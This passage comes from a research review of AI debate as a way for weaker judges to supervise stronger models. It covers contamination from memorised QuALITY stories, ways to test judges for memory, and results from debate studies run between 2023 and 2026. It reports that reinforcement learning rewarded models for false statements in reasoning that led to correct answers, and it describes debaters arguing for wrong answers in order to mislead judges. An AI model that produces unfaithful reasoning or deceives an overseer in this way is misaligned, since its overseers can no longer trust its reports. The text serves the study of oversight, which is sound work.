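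So a single copy of a story in the training data is probably not enough for a model to learn the story, but many varied discussions of it are. Debate experiments therefore create a risk, because their published transcripts discuss the plots at length. Debate researchers draw their questions from the training and development sets, whose answers are public. A developer who generates synthetic text from public-domain books could also teach a model these stories unintentionally.

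*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) still uses QuALITY as an example of knowledge that the open Qwen3 and Olmo models have not seen in pretraining. The experiment assumes this, and the assumption does not cover the much larger proprietary models that a debate study might use as judges.

Their results point to a second kind of contamination. They taught six models the QuALITY texts, then trained them by reinforcement learning to answer questions, rewarding only the final answer. Between 44% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement about the text. Training also rewarded the false statements in reasoning that led to a right answer, and the models became 5.7 percentage points more likely to select those statements later in a multiple-choice test. The increase was 0.5 points for false statements that training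 had not rewarded.

A judge trained in this way could retain both true and false information about a story. If that information favoured right and wrong answers equally often, the judge would score 50% without the debate, as if it knew nothing about the story, even though it would start many debates strongly favouring one answer.

### What to measure before choosing a judge

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of how models play characters in simulated story worlds, shows how thorough a check for memory can be. Its researchers ran five tests on every story with each of six models:

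- The model reads the opening 300 words and has to identify the work.
- It fills in a character's name that the researchers have removed from a 50-word passage.
- It reads 60 words and has to continue with the exact text.
- It predicts the ending from the title and a synopsis of the setup.
- It says whether it knows the story, given the title, author and place of publication.

A story stayed in the study only if none of the models showed any memory of it. People reviewed every suspicious result by hand. This mattered because models can often guess a common name, and some endings follow genre conventions, so a correct answer doesn't always mean the model remembers the story.

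The continuation test is especially relevant to debate studies because the usual naive baseline can underestimate how much of the story the judge will recall during the debate. The baseline gives the judge a question, such as why a captain turned back, with no title and often no distinctive name. In the debate, the same judge reads exact quotations, any of which might trigger recall of the rest of the story. Researchers could test for this by asking the judge to continue the quotations that debaters used.

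Researchers should also ask the judge every question without a debate, with and without the title and author, and record the probability it gives each answer. A question on which the judge is already 95% sure is a poor test, whether the judge is right or wrong. They should vary the order of the options, because Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The judge, including any person judging from home, must have no access to the internet, where searching for one quoted sentence could turn up the full text.

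Finally, the study needs the judge's accuracy with the full story. Khan and colleagues combine this with the naive baseline to calculate the performance gap recovered, the share of the possible improvement that a debate delivers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{debate} - \text{naive}}{\text{expert} - \text{naive}}.$$

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debate recovered about 60% of the gap. For human judges, the share depends on the ceiling. They were 88% accurate with debate and 60% without it, so debate recovered 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, but only 74% if it is 98%, the highest accuracy they reached when Khan and colleagues pooled their verdicts.

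This measure also works fairly well when a judge correctly remembers some answers. Suppose a judge remembers the right answers to 40% of the questions and is otherwise like GPT-4-Turbo. If guessing gives 50% accuracy on the other questions, the results in the three conditions change as follows.

| | No memory | Remembers 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50% | 70% |
| Debate | 76% | 86% |
| With the story | 92.5% | 95.5% |
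| Gap recovered | 61% | 61% |

The debate score rises by 10 points although the debates are no better, but the share of the gap recovered stays the same. The study loses precision, since only 60% of its questions still test anything. False memories are a worse problem because they can lower the debate score without showing up in the naive score. Researchers would have to check each question to find them.

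### Earlier tests with nothing hidden

Even a judge who knows nothing about the passage lacks only the text, whereas people who supervise advanced AI may lack the skill to follow an argument. Several groups tried to create such a skill gap in 2023 and 2024, with little success.

Khan and colleagues first had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks with no hidden information. On nine of them, the GPT-4 judge was less accurate than a single model that answered directly with the best of several prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch people's common misconceptions. Claude 2 also hadn't gained from debates when it served as a weaker judge, but Khan and colleagues recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

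Researchers at New York University asked people who couldn't program to judge which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while models argued for one output (consultancy) or both (debate). The judges could also use a search engine. In each of two pilots, five people judged ten debates and ten consultancies between them. On easy problems, GPT-4-Turbo couldn't make a competent case for a wrong output. On harder ones, Claude 3 Opus made too many mistakes even when defending the right output. Judges did well with a single consultant, so there was no deception for debate to correct. The researchers abandoned the design but didn't consider the results evidence against debate.

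Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three of the datasets, including QuALITY, came with an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one used questions with images. All the debaters in the main comparison were Gemini Pro 1.5. The table shows how debate affected four judges, compared with when they answered alone without the article.

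| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | More accurate | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | More accurate | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two middle rows because Gemma was probably too weak to benefit from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, which left no gap in skill. With so many comparisons, a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence, and they conclude that debate had little or no benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge. On the image questions, debate made no clear difference. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

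They also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. With an article to read, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with one adviser than with a debate. In the 2023 experiment with people, the estimated break-even point was an adviser accuracy of about 86%. When the model chose wrongly, though, judges caught the mistake much more often in a debate than with one adviser.

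In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements on the tasks with an article hidden from the judge, as Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY, but there was no clear pattern on the text-only tasks, where nothing was hidden. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge with no other source of information depends more on what the debaters write. If that is right, part of the best-known result on QuALITY comes from hiding the story.

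### Weaker judges in 2026

The models of 2026 are good enough for the tests that failed two years earlier, and debate now sometimes helps judges who can see the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a weaker judge assess solutions to programming and logic problems, giving it either a debate between a proposer and a critic or only the proposer's case for its own solution. They measured the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

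| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (logic) | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

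The three large gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. A gap in problem-solving ability isn't enough to produce a gain, since the second pair has a wider gap than the first and gained nothing. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. With only five pairs, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

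A judge can check an objection to a program by working through the input that supposedly breaks it. In a hidden-story debate, the judge can check only the quotations, so QuALITY can't show whether a judge tends to check objections this way.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model by debate on mathematics problems, with a judge that could solve about two thirds of them. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the reference answers. The gain of about 2 points is small, but it closes 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the reference answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy didn't drop after its peak as training continued.

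Debate did much worse on questions that were further beyond the judge's ability. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at expert-level questions from three benchmarks, including GPQA, on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. When the models instead worked together to find the source of their disagreement, and could change their answers, the judges were right 62.1% of the time.

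Jiang and colleagues use results like these to argue that withholding a text is a poor stand-in for a lack of ability. Their alternative, however, assumes that the models are honestly trying to find the answer, while debate researchers usually want to know what happens when one of them tries to mislead the judge. When the two models come to agree, the judge mostly accepts their answer, so much of the improvement may come from the models correcting each other.

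#### People without the relevant expertise

Carro and colleagues tested human judges, and the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, only one of which tested debate with a single judge. The reported percentages are consistent with 92 people in that experiment and 80 in consultancy. Each person answered a question, read one debate or consultancy, and answered again.

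Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 8, so they don't clearly show that debate is better.

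Two other groups read a debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy had risen by 11 and 4 points before the discussion, but neither gain was significant after correction for the number of tests. Together, the results suggest that debate improves the accuracy of people who lack expertise by perhaps 10 points. This is much smaller than the 28-point difference between Khan and colleagues' naive and debate conditions, where people lacked only access to the story.

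### Reasons to keep hiding the story

The strongest argument for using QuALITY today is that it has become hard to find other material that capable models don't already know. Carro and colleagues chose little-known topics, yet five proprietary models used as judges were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate. To get judges who started out wrong, the researchers had to write false beliefs into the models' instructions. A judge that can't see an obscure story doesn't need such instructions, provided the checks for memory show that it doesn't remember the story from training.

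Hiding the story also lets researchers control the gap between the debaters and the judge. They know exactly what the judge lacks, and they can close the gap by giving the judge the text. With a gap in skill, it is often unclear how large the gap is or whether the debaters are good enough to exploit it, as researchers at New York University found. QuALITY's answers also come from people, so nobody has to trust a model to supply them.

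The objection is that withholding the article may create the wrong kind of gap between debaters and judge. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, every judge did best when it read the article itself, including Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debates about it. Giving the judge the text is therefore better than debate when it's possible. Debate is meant for cases where this wouldn't help, because the judge couldn't understand the material or get through it in time. Khan and colleagues add that a strong model may know things it can't quote from any source, and a quotation checker can't verify those.

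Debates in which the judge can't see the story can still test whether a new training method makes debaters quote more honestly, or whether people find the right answer when a 2026 model argues for the wrong one. People who haven't read the stories can still serve as judges, and the human judges in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study faced no debater stronger than GPT-4-Turbo. These debates can't test whether a judge would notice a flawed step in a proof, because the judge would need to see the proof.
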